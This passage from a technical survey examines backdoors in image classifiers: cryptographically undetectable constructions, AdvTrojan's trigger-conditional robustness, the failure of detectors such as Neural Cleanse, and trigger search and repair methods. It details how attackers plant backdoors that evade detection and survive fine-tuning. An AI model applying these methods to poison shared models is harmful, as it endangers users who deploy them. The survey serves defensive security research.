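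The impossibility argument doesn't rule this out, because the user certifies a new, averaged model rather than the classifier that the trainer delivered. The guarantee holds for the averaged model whether or not the original has a backdoor.

Averaging lowers accuracy. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are evenly spread over some region, averaging adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error. For CIFAR-10 pictures and $\sigma=0.5$, that is about $55L$, so the bound is useful only if $L$ is very small. The user can instead measure the averaged model's accuracy on test pictures. Averaging is also slow, because estimating the score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the original model for each picture, according to the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use.

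Smoothing protects only up to the distance the user chooses. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a backdoor that makes larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the tag survives some noise. The user can add more noise, but this reduces accuracy further. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that removing some backdoors could take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless even on clean inputs.

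The user could instead prevent the backdoor by requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with random numbers that the user supplied. Producing this proof takes the trainer considerably more computation. The approach also assumes that the user knows which procedure to ask for, so it works better when the trainer provides only computing power than when the trainer provides expertise.

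### Pre-trained image classifiers

The 2022 white-box proofs did not cover the deep networks that people download and use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the ReLU construction to extend a similar guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers. The attacker changes only the final fully connected layers, which turn the network's internal features into a class.

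Let $w$ be the weights leading into one unit in these layers. The attacker replaces them with

$$\tilde w=w+\eta+\xi s,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, $s$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number. The term $\xi s$ carries the backdoor, and the noise hides it. The attacker also computes a trigger that pushes the internal features along the secret direction. The altered layers pass this signal on until it reaches the output for the chosen class.

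The proof compares the backdoored network with a reference network whose weights, $w+\eta$, include the noise but not the backdoor. Telling the two apart amounts to detecting slightly greater variation along an unknown sparse direction, a problem called *sparse PCA*. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the reference network because it gives almost exactly the same answers as the original network.

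This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one, which compared backdoored networks with the normal output of honest training. Honest trainers do not usually add noise to finished weights, so a tester might notice the noise. But the noise alone would not prove there was a backdoor.

The experiments covered three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). These are the averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10:

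| | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, original | 80.2% | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Clean accuracy, reference with noise only | 80.0% | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored | 74.1% | 78.3% | 97.3% |
| Backdoor success rate | 99.5% | 93.5% | 99.6% |

The backdoor was less reliable on the other data sets. On traffic signs it succeeded between 60.8% and 75.0% of the time, with large differences between runs.

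The backdoored ResNet-18 networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the reference networks. Because the reference networks' accuracy hardly varied, a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of the backdoored ones just by measuring it, which is an efficient test. The theorem's guarantee holds as the layers become ever wider, but it doesn't specify how wide they must be, and these ResNet-18 networks may be too small for it to apply. The vision transformer is a more convincing case because the backdoor lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

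Choudhary and colleagues also ran three backdoor detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference networks in each of the nine settings. They measured each detector's advantage as the difference between the share of backdoored networks and the share of reference networks that it flagged, so a perfect detector would score 1.

| Detector | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 0.01 |
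| UNICORN | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.12 |

With only ten networks in each group, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in eight of the nine settings, which suggests that it was poorly suited to these networks. UNICORN did better in some settings. On traffic signs, it flagged five of the ten backdoored transformers and none of the reference ones. The experiments are consistent with the theorem but support it only modestly.

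None of this shows that a robust classifier can contain such a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues started from classifiers trained on clean data without modification, and their main results don't include robust accuracy. Such classifiers usually fail a PGD test at 8/255 almost completely, so a user who ran the test would reject them with or without a backdoor. The trigger could also change each pixel by up to 24/255, three times the usual limit, so a standard robustness test would not necessarily cover it.

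Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. After 20 epochs, the backdoor still worked over 99% of the time in the ConvNet and the transformer on CIFAR-10, but its success rate in the ResNet-18 on house numbers had dropped from 80.4% to 3.1%. Clean accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived, so a user could easily conclude that fine-tuning had repaired a network that still contained the backdoor.

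### Different inputs with nearly the same output

The guarantees so far do not rule out detection by a tester with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe a backdoor that causes a different kind of failure and is *statistically undetectable*, meaning that the honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution. No test can reliably distinguish them, however long it runs.

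The failure is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The key holder changes an input and the output stays almost the same, when it should have changed noticeably. For instance, a face-recognition system might match two different faces.

The first layer of the network multiplies the input by a random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Then

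$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$. For example, if $A$ has the single row $(0.7,-1.2,0.5)$ and $z=(1,1,1)$, the inputs $(10,20,30)$ and $(11,21,31)$ both give −2.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of the key by its *backdoor strength*:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest output difference the key holder gets}}.$$

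A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder a real advantage, which the Fourier backdoor of 2022 did not provide. Here the strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$, under standard lattice assumptions.

The statistical guarantee also depends on strong compression. The difference between the two distributions is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, which gives $\sqrt{256/784}\approx0.57$. That bound is too weak to guarantee much, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work. They also describe a simple test that achieves an advantage of about this order. It adds up the squares of the weights in $A$, since the backdoor makes this total slightly smaller.

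In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a much stronger backdoor in a single layer with $n=100$ and $m=20$. Using the key reduced the size of the output difference to $2.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best of three other algorithms reached only 0.09. At that strength, the honest and backdoored matrices are statistically distinguishable. The researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to distinguish them, but they have not proved it.

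These results do not extend the argument about robust accuracy to deep classifiers. A robustness test looks for small changes to the input that alter the answer, and this backdoor keeps the output from changing. The proof also requires that no layer after the first loses information. This excludes the usual final layer that reduces many features to ten classes, so the Fashion-MNIST network produced lists of features instead of class names.

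### The unproved assumptions

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about which problems are hard, and the assumptions differ in strength.

| Construction | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | reversing at least one easily computed function |
| Fourier backdoor | finding short vectors in lattices, even with a quantum computer |
| ReLU backdoor and Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor | finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph |
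| Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor | lattice problems, for outsiders who look for equally close outputs |

The signature backdoor requires the weakest assumption. If researchers broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another, and secure schemes exist as long as some function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The Fourier backdoor has no such alternative, because its secrecy depends specifically on lattice problems being hard. Better methods for solving lattice problems would leave the statistical guarantee of Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor intact, but they might let outsiders do what the key holder can do.

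Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than that of the signature backdoor. Known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than brute force, though not efficiently, and the theory does not establish how quickly a tester's advantage must shrink as networks grow.

As of July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues considered the lattice assumptions well tested because cryptographers had examined them closely while choosing new encryption standards. This scrutiny is good evidence for the assumptions but does not prove them, and a faster algorithm could show that they are false. The proof that the Fourier backdoor is undetectable would then no longer apply, but users would still need a practical way to turn the algorithm into a detector.

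## When users would trust such a classifier, and where their reasoning fails

A backdoor does harm only if somebody deploys the classifier that contains it. Liu and colleagues argue that AdvTrojan makes deployment more likely, because a user who tests the infected classifier against perturbations will think it is robust. The danger is greatest when the user didn't see the training and must rely mostly on test results.

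### Training that the user cannot see

The simplest case is a downloaded model. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that people who download one must judge it from its weights alone. An attacker doesn't need to train a good classifier. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, alters its weights slightly to plant the backdoor, and shares the result.

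A company that pays somebody else to train its model has the same problem. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an outside trainer may control the source code as well as the data. That code can include the random number generator, where Goldwasser and colleagues hid their Fourier backdoor.

In federated learning, the organiser cannot watch the participants train. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a phone with malware and so controls its data, local training and updates. The attacker can change tactics from round to round, but cannot change how the server combines updates or how honest participants train. NIST adds that most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

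Training a classifier in-house doesn't remove the risk of a backdoor, because a member of the team could poison the model. The insider's colleagues may trust that model more than a downloaded one, although they know no more about what the insider did than they would about what a stranger did to a downloaded model.

These settings are all plausible, but there is little evidence of real attacks. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Its real-world examples are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from new data after release. None of these examples involved a user accepting a backdoored classifier because it had passed a robustness test.

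### How people choose and check models

Most people who download a model see its popularity before they see any test result. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026, which users can sort by downloads or likes. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and not very small, only 66,909 had two or more likes, so other users' opinions are usually not much help. Popular models tended to have longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers. None of the 31 features in the study was a robustness score or a backdoor check. The closest was whether the model's page reported any performance results. The study describes what popular models have in common and does not show how users decide, but a user who sorts by downloads learns nothing about security from the ranking.

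Popularity is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), for example, a German sentiment classifier ranked 12th by popularity but 266th by performance on one of the tests.

A more careful user might choose a model from RobustBench. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on the submitted models instead of relying on the figures in the original papers. Users can load many of the models with a single line of code. Bunzel counted 186 robust models in RobustBench's four rankings for adversarial perturbations.

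RobustBench accepts a classifier only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same answer for the same input, and it does not run an optimisation procedure to produce it. These rules keep out models that defeat standard attacks without being robust. An AdvTrojan network would probably satisfy all three, because it is a conventional network with unusual weights. This is not a fault in the leaderboard, whose creators describe robustness to small perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient". Most entries come from papers at leading conferences, which gives users some reason to trust their origin, but the ranking contains no evidence about backdoors.

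Users can also test a model themselves. The RobustBench tutorial loads a model with an official robust accuracy of 59.53% and attacks it on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 58% of them correctly under PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. With so few images, the second figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A check this small would show that a model is not completely fragile, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a good robust model from a mediocre one.

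Official guidance covers backdoors and adversarial attacks separately. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber-security centre, the NCSC, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint advice on AI supply chains from security agencies in eight countries. The advice has separate headings for data poisoning, model poisoning (which includes backdoors) and evasion (the usual security term for attacks with adversarial inputs), each with its own question for the supplier. For model poisoning, the question is how the supplier makes sure that nobody has maliciously modified the model, and for evasion, it is how the supplier designs the model to withstand unusual inputs.

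NIST's taxonomy also separates poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. The division is sensible because the attacks need different kinds of access and have different remedies. However, satisfactory results from separate checks for poisoning and evasion do not prove that the model withstands a combined attack such as AdvTrojan. Liu and colleagues quote a similar warning from Weng and colleagues, who wrote that defending against one type of attack at a time can create "a false sense of security".

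Legal requirements are taking effect slowly. The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert lists this requirement as in force since July 2026, with a grace period. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's core compliance dates have moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The argument behind the trust

A user who deploys a classifier because of its robustness score is relying on an argument with three premises:

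- The attack came close to the worst case in the tested region.
- Real inputs will stay in that region.
- Nobody holds secret knowledge of the model.

The user concludes that the model is safe to deploy, assuming that the ordinary pictures in the test resemble those the model will classify in use. The tested region consists of all pictures within the perturbation budget of an ordinary picture. "Safe" can only mean that the model will do about as well as its score. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

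The user needs the premise about secrets because they know only that the best available attack found few errors. That attack may have missed the worst case, so to conclude that the model is safe, the user must also assume that real attackers know no more than the tester did. The premise would be unnecessary if the user knew that the attack came close to the worst case and that inputs stay in the region, since even an attacker with a secret key could then do little more damage than the test did.

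#### Did the attack come close to the worst case?

Two tools could each warn a user who had relied on a weak attack. AttackBench, the framework behind the scores of Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks fairly by giving each the same number of queries to the model. *Auto-ART* automatically checks for gradient masking, and detected it in 11 of 12 set-ups known to have it.

However, AttackBench can only compare attacks with one another. If every attack misses the same errors, as they would with a signature backdoor, the best of them will look nearly optimal even though the true worst case is still unknown.

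Even without a backdoor, the figure for a model at the top of the leaderboard can change. Bunzel ranks one CIFAR-10 model first with 75.28%, but RobustBench's own table of downloadable models gives it 73.10% and puts it second, behind a model with 73.71%. This is probably because the table shows the lowest accuracy under any attack, and another attack lowered this model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did. A difference of two points hardly matters to most users, but it suggests that AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case.

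#### Will real inputs stay in the tested region?

High robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't guarantee good performance on larger image changes, and these classifiers often do poorly on them even without an attacker. The RobustBench tutorial tests four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classifies 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage.

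Real attackers don't stay within the perturbation budget either. NIST describes a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including some by people who wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else.

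Whether inputs stay in the region therefore depends on who can alter them and how, and a robustness score does not include that information. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) criticises existing robustness tools for leaving out such facts about deployment. Its own method starts with a questionnaire about one threat, such as an employee or a customer, that covers how easily that person could change the model's inputs and how much a wrong answer would matter. A factory that photographs its own products in a locked room has better grounds for assuming that inputs stay in the region than a website that accepts pictures from strangers.

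#### Does anybody hold a secret?

Users can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model on ordinary or perturbed pictures, so they need evidence about where it came from. The joint guidance recommends trusted suppliers, but some common technical checks give less assurance than they seem to. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that the user received the file the supplier published, but not that the file was clean. Secure file formats keep malicious program code out of a model file, but they don't stop a backdoor that is entirely in the weights.

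The guidance also suggests training several models on different data and investigating any that give different answers. That could reveal many kinds of poisoning, but it would probably miss AdvTrojan unless the comparison included pictures with both the trigger and a perturbation.

The five cases break the user's argument in different places:

| Case | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|
| AdvTrojan | The trigger takes pictures outside the tested region, and the attacker secretly knows which pattern does this. |
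| Catastrophic overfitting | The one-step attack doesn't come close to the worst case, because it misses errors within the budget that a many-step attack can find. |
| Honeypot defences | Standard attacks run into the trapdoors, so they don't come close to the worst case for the classifier and detector together. |
| Adversarial training on poisoned data | A trigger such as a patch takes pictures outside the tested region. |
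| Signature backdoor | The holder of a secret key can find errors inside the tested region that every efficient attack misses. |

### Is the robustness fake?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the infected AdvTrojan classifier "can successfully defend" against perturbations when the trigger is absent. The phrase "fake robustness" suggests instead that the classifier is not robust and that the test result is wrong.

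It helps to separate two quantities. Let $R_{\text{clean}}$ be the exact robust accuracy around clean pictures, and $R_{\text{trigger}}$ the same quantity around pictures that carry the trigger $t$. For a random picture $x$ with correct class $y$,

$$R_{\text{trigger}}=\Pr\big[f(x+t+\delta)=y\ \text{for every}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

A standard test estimates only $R_{\text{clean}}$, so AdvTrojan's two CIFAR-10 results under attack, 39.82% without a working trigger and 0.27% with one, do not contradict each other. The user wrongly assumes that a model with a respectable $R_{\text{clean}}$ also has a respectable $R_{\text{trigger}}$.

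The robustness around clean pictures is probably real, although Liu and colleagues tried only gradient-based attacks. If a stronger attack reduced $R_{\text{clean}}$ to almost nothing, it would be correct to call this robustness "fake".

With the signature backdoor, the robustness itself is false. The backdoor can reduce $R_{\text{clean}}$ to zero without changing the test result, so the user is wrong about the pictures that the test was supposed to cover. A network that has collapsed through catastrophic overfitting also has false robustness, but anyone can discover this with a better attack.

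Liu and colleagues' choice of words has some justification. The attacker trains the classifier to resist perturbations so that users will trust it, and users care about how it behaves in use, not only within a stated distance of clean pictures. Protection that an attacker can switch off may be worth very little to them. Whether the robustness is false also depends on the region tested. If a test allowed any small square as well as a perturbation of 8/255, AdvTrojan's true robust accuracy in that larger region would be close to zero, and a high score there would be false.

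*Conditional robustness* would still be a more accurate name than "fake robustness" for what AdvTrojan has, because it prompts users to ask whether the robustness score applies beyond the inputs tested. "Fake robustness" wrongly suggests that a stronger attack on the same clean pictures would expose the problem.

### Could the attacker have used an adversarial patch instead?

AdvTrojan's trigger is a visible square, and a sceptic could object that the robustness score doesn't cover visible patterns. An attacker who adds one is outside the *threat model*, the set of changes that an attacker can make under the test's assumptions. Such an attacker may not need a backdoor, because they could use an *adversarial patch*, a conspicuous pattern computed to make an unmodified classifier fail. NIST describes two similar attacks on physical objects, in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier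 with black and white stickers and face-recognition systems with printed spectacle frames.

The objection is fairly strong. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. An adversarial patch requires control of only the test picture, so it is often easier. The objection applies especially to AdvTrojan because the attacker must also add a perturbation to the picture, which usually requires digital access to all its pixels, and an attacker with that much access has many other options.

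A planted weakness is not always clearly different from a natural one. NIST summarises a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without extra assumptions about the attack.

What a backdoor can add is advance preparation, reuse and secrecy, although their value varies from case to case.

With AdvTrojan, the attacker can prepare the trigger and the perturbation on a separate, ordinary classifier, without querying the deployed one. The advantage is limited, because NIST reports that attackers can often transfer ordinary adversarial examples between models too, and that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the model is public, anyone can download it and compute an adversarial patch. Preparation matters more when the attacker poisons data for a private model, because the attacker already knows the trigger but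 may never see the model's weights or answers.

An attacker can also reuse a trigger, such as the single bright pixel of Gu and colleagues. Some adversarial perturbations are reusable too. NIST describes *universal perturbations*, single patterns that fool a classifier on most pictures and often work on other networks. With AdvTrojan, the attacker can reuse only the square, because the perturbation has to fit each picture.

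The strongest part of the reply is that a backdoor can stay hidden. A user can test a model without a backdoor against adversarial patches, measure the damage and decide not to use it where strangers can add stickers. If the model has a backdoor, the same test may miss the extra weakness unless the search happens to find the trigger. The attacker also chooses what the trigger looks like. A computed patch needs particular colours and shapes, which may look strange, but NIST describes face-recognition backdoors that respond to ordinary sunglasses or earrings, which a guard might find less suspicious than a brightly patterned frame.

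The objection doesn't apply when the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, as it can with a signature backdoor. The attack is then within the threat model, so the robustness score was supposed to cover it.

A backdoor attack that uses a visible patch as its trigger succeeds when the attacker can add conspicuous patterns without anybody noticing. In that setting, a clean classifier of the same quality would fail just as badly under a patch of the same size, so the backdoor adds little harm. But the user's reasoning was already unsound, because real inputs would leave the tested region with or without a backdoor.

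An experiment could test how much the backdoor adds in AdvTrojan by attacking the adversarially trained counterpart with a computed patch the same size as the square and a perturbation within the same budget. If the counterpart's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell close to AdvTrojan's 0.27%, the objection would be largely right. If it stayed near 30%, most of AdvTrojan's drop in accuracy would come from the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' control with a randomly placed white square doesn't settle this, because nobody had designed that square to fool the classifier.

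## Testing for triggers and perturbations together

To catch a combined attack, a tester can measure accuracy on clean pictures, pictures with only a perturbation, pictures with only a trigger, and pictures with both. An AdvTrojan classifier is designed to fail only on pictures with both.

The most useful figure is the extra damage that a perturbation does when the trigger is present. With $A$ for accuracy, it is

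$$(A_{\text{trigger}}-A_{\text{both}})-(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}).$$

On CIFAR-10, AdvTrojan's trigger alone left accuracy unchanged. A perturbation therefore lowered the infected classifier's accuracy by about 89 percentage points with the trigger and 49 without it, a difference of 40. In the federated-learning experiment, the difference was about 28 points. Any patch may cover part of the object and make a picture somewhat easier to attack, so the tester also needs to measure this difference for a classifier without a backdoor.

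Testing for both together is hard because the tester doesn't know which trigger to add. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels can go in 900 places on a CIFAR-10 picture. If every pixel is black or white, there are 512 patterns for each place, or 460,800 candidates. If the pixels can have any colour, there are about $10^{65}$ patterns for each place. With an ordinary backdoor, the tester only has to add each candidate to a few pictures and check the classifier's predictions. With AdvTrojan, the tester must also rerun the adversarial attack on those pictures for every candidate, because the trigger has no effect by itself.

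A short list of likely triggers is still worth testing. AdvTrojan's published trigger is a plain white square, and a tester who slides white squares of several sizes across the picture would probably find it. An attacker who expected that test could choose a less obvious pattern.

### Searching for the trigger

Liu and colleagues tried to find the trigger by optimisation, using an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. For each class $c$, they searched for a pattern $t$ that minimises

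$$L(\theta,x+t+\delta,c)+L(\theta,x+t,y)+\|t\|_2,$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\delta$ is a perturbation computed after adding $t$. The first term is small when the pattern and the perturbation together send pictures to class $c$. The second is small when the pattern alone leaves the answer correct, which excludes ordinary triggers and adversarial patches. The third keeps the pattern small. They then looked for a class with an unusually small pattern, as Neural Cleanse does.

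Liu and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points. In the typical failure they describe, every class had an anomaly index far below the threshold, so the tool flagged none of them. They could not lower the threshold, because the tool would then have flagged many classes in uninfected classifiers.

They blame the size of the search. The best perturbation is different for every picture and changes whenever the candidate pattern changes, and few small patterns satisfy the first two terms at once. The trigger's threshold effect probably made the search harder, because a faint copy of the trigger provides little guidance.

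The rule for comparing classes may also explain the failure. AdvTrojan's square helps a perturbation reach any class, so a perfect search would find roughly the same square for all ten classes. No class would then have an unusually small pattern, and the tool would not flag the classifier. A better test would search without a target class and compare the pattern's size with the size needed on a clean classifier. Liu and colleagues report no such test. Their result shows only that one adaptation of Neural Cleanse failed, not that joint searches can't work. A proof that every efficient search must fail exists only for cryptographic backdoors.

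Liu and colleagues dismissed two other detectors without running them. ABS stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for one that sharply changes the classifier's answer. They expect it to fail because AdvTrojan's trigger affects many neurons and doesn't change the answer by itself. Februus removes the part of a picture that most influences the answer and fills the gap with generated content. They argue that it would have to replace almost the whole picture, because the perturbation covers all of it. But their results suggest that removing the trigger square alone would restore the classifier's resistance. A better reason to doubt Februus is that it might not pick out the square, since the square doesn't determine the answer.

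### Perturbation attacks as backdoor detectors

A test that takes less work is to run an ordinary perturbation attack and count how often each wrong class appears. If the backdoor has made the attacker's class easy to reach, many perturbed pictures might end up there even without the trigger.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found such a drift in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They planted a backdoor with class 0 as its target, then attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with an *untargeted* attack, which accepts any wrong answer. More than 40% of the perturbed pictures were classified as class 0, whereas a classifier without a backdoor spread its wrong answers almost evenly across the classes. The drift was towards the backdoor's target class whichever class they chose, and it occurred with several kinds of trigger and on three data sets.

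The perturbed pictures also resembled triggered ones in their internal features. For a patch trigger like that of Gu and colleagues, the average distance between the two sets of features was 0.97, compared with 2.09 when Niu and colleagues perturbed the pictures using a clean classifier.

They support the finding with a theorem about linear classifiers. Let $r$ be the perturbation, $r_P$ the part of it that points along the trigger $P$, and $a$ the number of poisoned pictures multiplied by $\|P\|^2$. Then, under certain conditions on the data and the budget,

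$$\frac{\|r_P\|}{\|r\|}\ge\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,a}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2a^2+(a+b)^2}},$$

where $b$ is a positive number that shrinks as the clean pictures become easier to classify. Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. That is too strong, because the right-hand side never exceeds 0.38, however many pictures the attacker poisons. Still, a random direction among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically give only about 0.02, so the theorem does predict a real link.

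In March 2026, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reported the opposite result for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Under untargeted PGD, the attacker's class was among the least common wrong answers. With WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture, the classifier put only 1.03% of the pictures in that class. The paper attributes this to untargeted attacks crossing the nearest decision boundary, which for most pictures doesn't lead to the attacker's class.

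In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found that the drift varies greatly with the data set and the trigger. They used PGD at 8/255 to attack 3,200 clean pictures for each of several vision transformers with known backdoors, taken from a public benchmark. The table shows the share of pictures that ended up in the attacker's class when 10% of the training data was poisoned. If the pictures were spread evenly across the classes, that share would be roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

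| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended (pattern over the whole picture) | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| SSBA (faint pattern, different for each picture) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the drift is mostly limited to data sets with few classes, except for some faint triggers. PGD can imitate a faint trigger within its budget, but not a conspicuous patch. Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. With BppAttack on CIFAR-100, perturbations that reached the attacker's class changed the middle layers in a similar direction to the trigger (cosine similarity above 0.8). With the BadNets patch, the similarity stayed close to zero until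 the last layers.

However, the number of classes and the kind of trigger can't explain why the two ResNet studies disagree, because both used CIFAR-10 and several of the same triggers. The strength of the backdoor might explain it. The WaNet trigger worked on 60% of pictures in the March 2026 study and 99.5% in the study by Niu and colleagues, whose classifier also had higher clean accuracy (94%, compared with about 79%). Individual models also differ a great deal. When Karayalçin and colleagues used a BppAttack model with 5% poisoning instead of 10%, the share on CIFAR-10 rose from 20.5% to 59%.

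A strong drift towards one class is therefore a good reason to investigate, ideally by comparing the model with a clean one of the same design. It isn't proof, since Karayalçin and colleagues found that other classes sometimes attracted as many perturbed pictures as the attacker's target class. An even spread provides almost no reassurance. There is no reason to expect a drift with AdvTrojan, for example, because its trigger doesn't favour any class.

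### Alternative triggers

A *targeted* attack, which aims at one particular class, reaches the attacker's class far more often. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, targeted PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures for three of the four triggers. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's class could aim at each class in turn. But ordinary classifiers are also easy to push into a chosen class, so a high success rate doesn't show that a classifier has a backdoor.

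The paper therefore describes a more specific attack. The attack first measures the average change that the real trigger causes in the network's internal features. It then searches for perturbations that reach the attacker's class and change the features in the same direction. These *alternative triggers* look different from the original but seem to activate the same backdoor. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, they worked on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

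An experiment on the internal features suggests that the measured direction matters. The researchers took 100 clean pictures and moved their features towards those of triggered pictures, without changing the pictures. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% when the features had moved 60% of the way, and to nearly 100% at the end.

Alternative triggers matter most to users who have tried to repair a model. On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still worked 74% to 87% of the time. After repair with another method, NAD, the original trigger worked 7% to 10% of the time and alternative triggers worked 63% to 85% of the time. When the researchers trained infected models to give the correct answer on the alternative triggers, the success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above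 95% for three of the four kinds of backdoor.

These results probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived. A budget of 32/255 is four times the usual one, and a targeted attack of that size can fool most classifiers that never had a backdoor. The fairest comparison would be with a clean classifier that had gone through the same repair. The results still show that a user can't declare a model safe just because the known trigger has stopped working.

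The paper also argues that alternative triggers make backdoors easier to detect, because the defender only needs to find one of many patterns. That may be true in principle, but a user who suspects a model is backdoored can't run the guided attack without the original trigger. If several patterns could switch off AdvTrojan's robustness, a joint search would also have more chances to succeed.

### The evidence behind backdoor detectors

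Most backdoor defences have had fairly easy tests. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The tests rarely included triggers that people can't see, or poisoned pictures with correct labels. Abad and colleagues also list the lack of tests against attackers who know the defence as one of the main gaps in the field.

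Their own 3,000 experiments confirmed that results on simple data often fail to carry over to harder data. But the experiments did not test combined attacks, because none of the five attacks they used requires a separate perturbation when the model is used.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues examined what detectors could look for by measuring the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in the input pictures, the network's internal features and its weights. Their main comparison covered 76 infected ResNet-18 models on four data sets.

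No single attack left the smallest trace in all three places. BppAttack changed the pictures least. Adap-Patch, which tries to make triggered pictures look normal inside the network, left the smallest trace in the features. Grond, the attack that Xu and colleagues had tried against adversarial training, left the smallest trace in the weights. Attacks that changed the pictures less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights (average rank correlation −0.28).

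This is encouraging for defenders, because an attack that hides from one kind of inspection may be visible to another. However, a small trace can mean that the backdoor barely works, and Adap-Patch succeeded on only 30.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures at the higher of the two poisoning rates. Removing the weaker backdoors didn't change which attack came first in each place, but it left only two Adap-Patch models at a minimum success rate of 60% and one at 80%.

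The other problem is that most measurements of features and weights require the trigger or the poisoned data, which a researcher has but a user who downloads a model does not. One measurement uses only the weights and estimates how strongly the most influential channel can affect later layers. On CIFAR-10, it gave 6.09 for a clean network and 17.8 for one backdoored by DFBA, an attack that puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer. But it gave only 3.60 for a network infected with Grond, so a user looking for unusually high values would have found that network less suspicious than the clean one.

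Grond is especially relevant to robustness tests because it can survive adversarial training. Tajalli and colleagues found that its trigger changed CIFAR-10 pixels by at most about 9/255 on average, just above the usual budget of 8/255. A perturbation test with a slightly larger budget would include changes of that size but might still not find the trigger.

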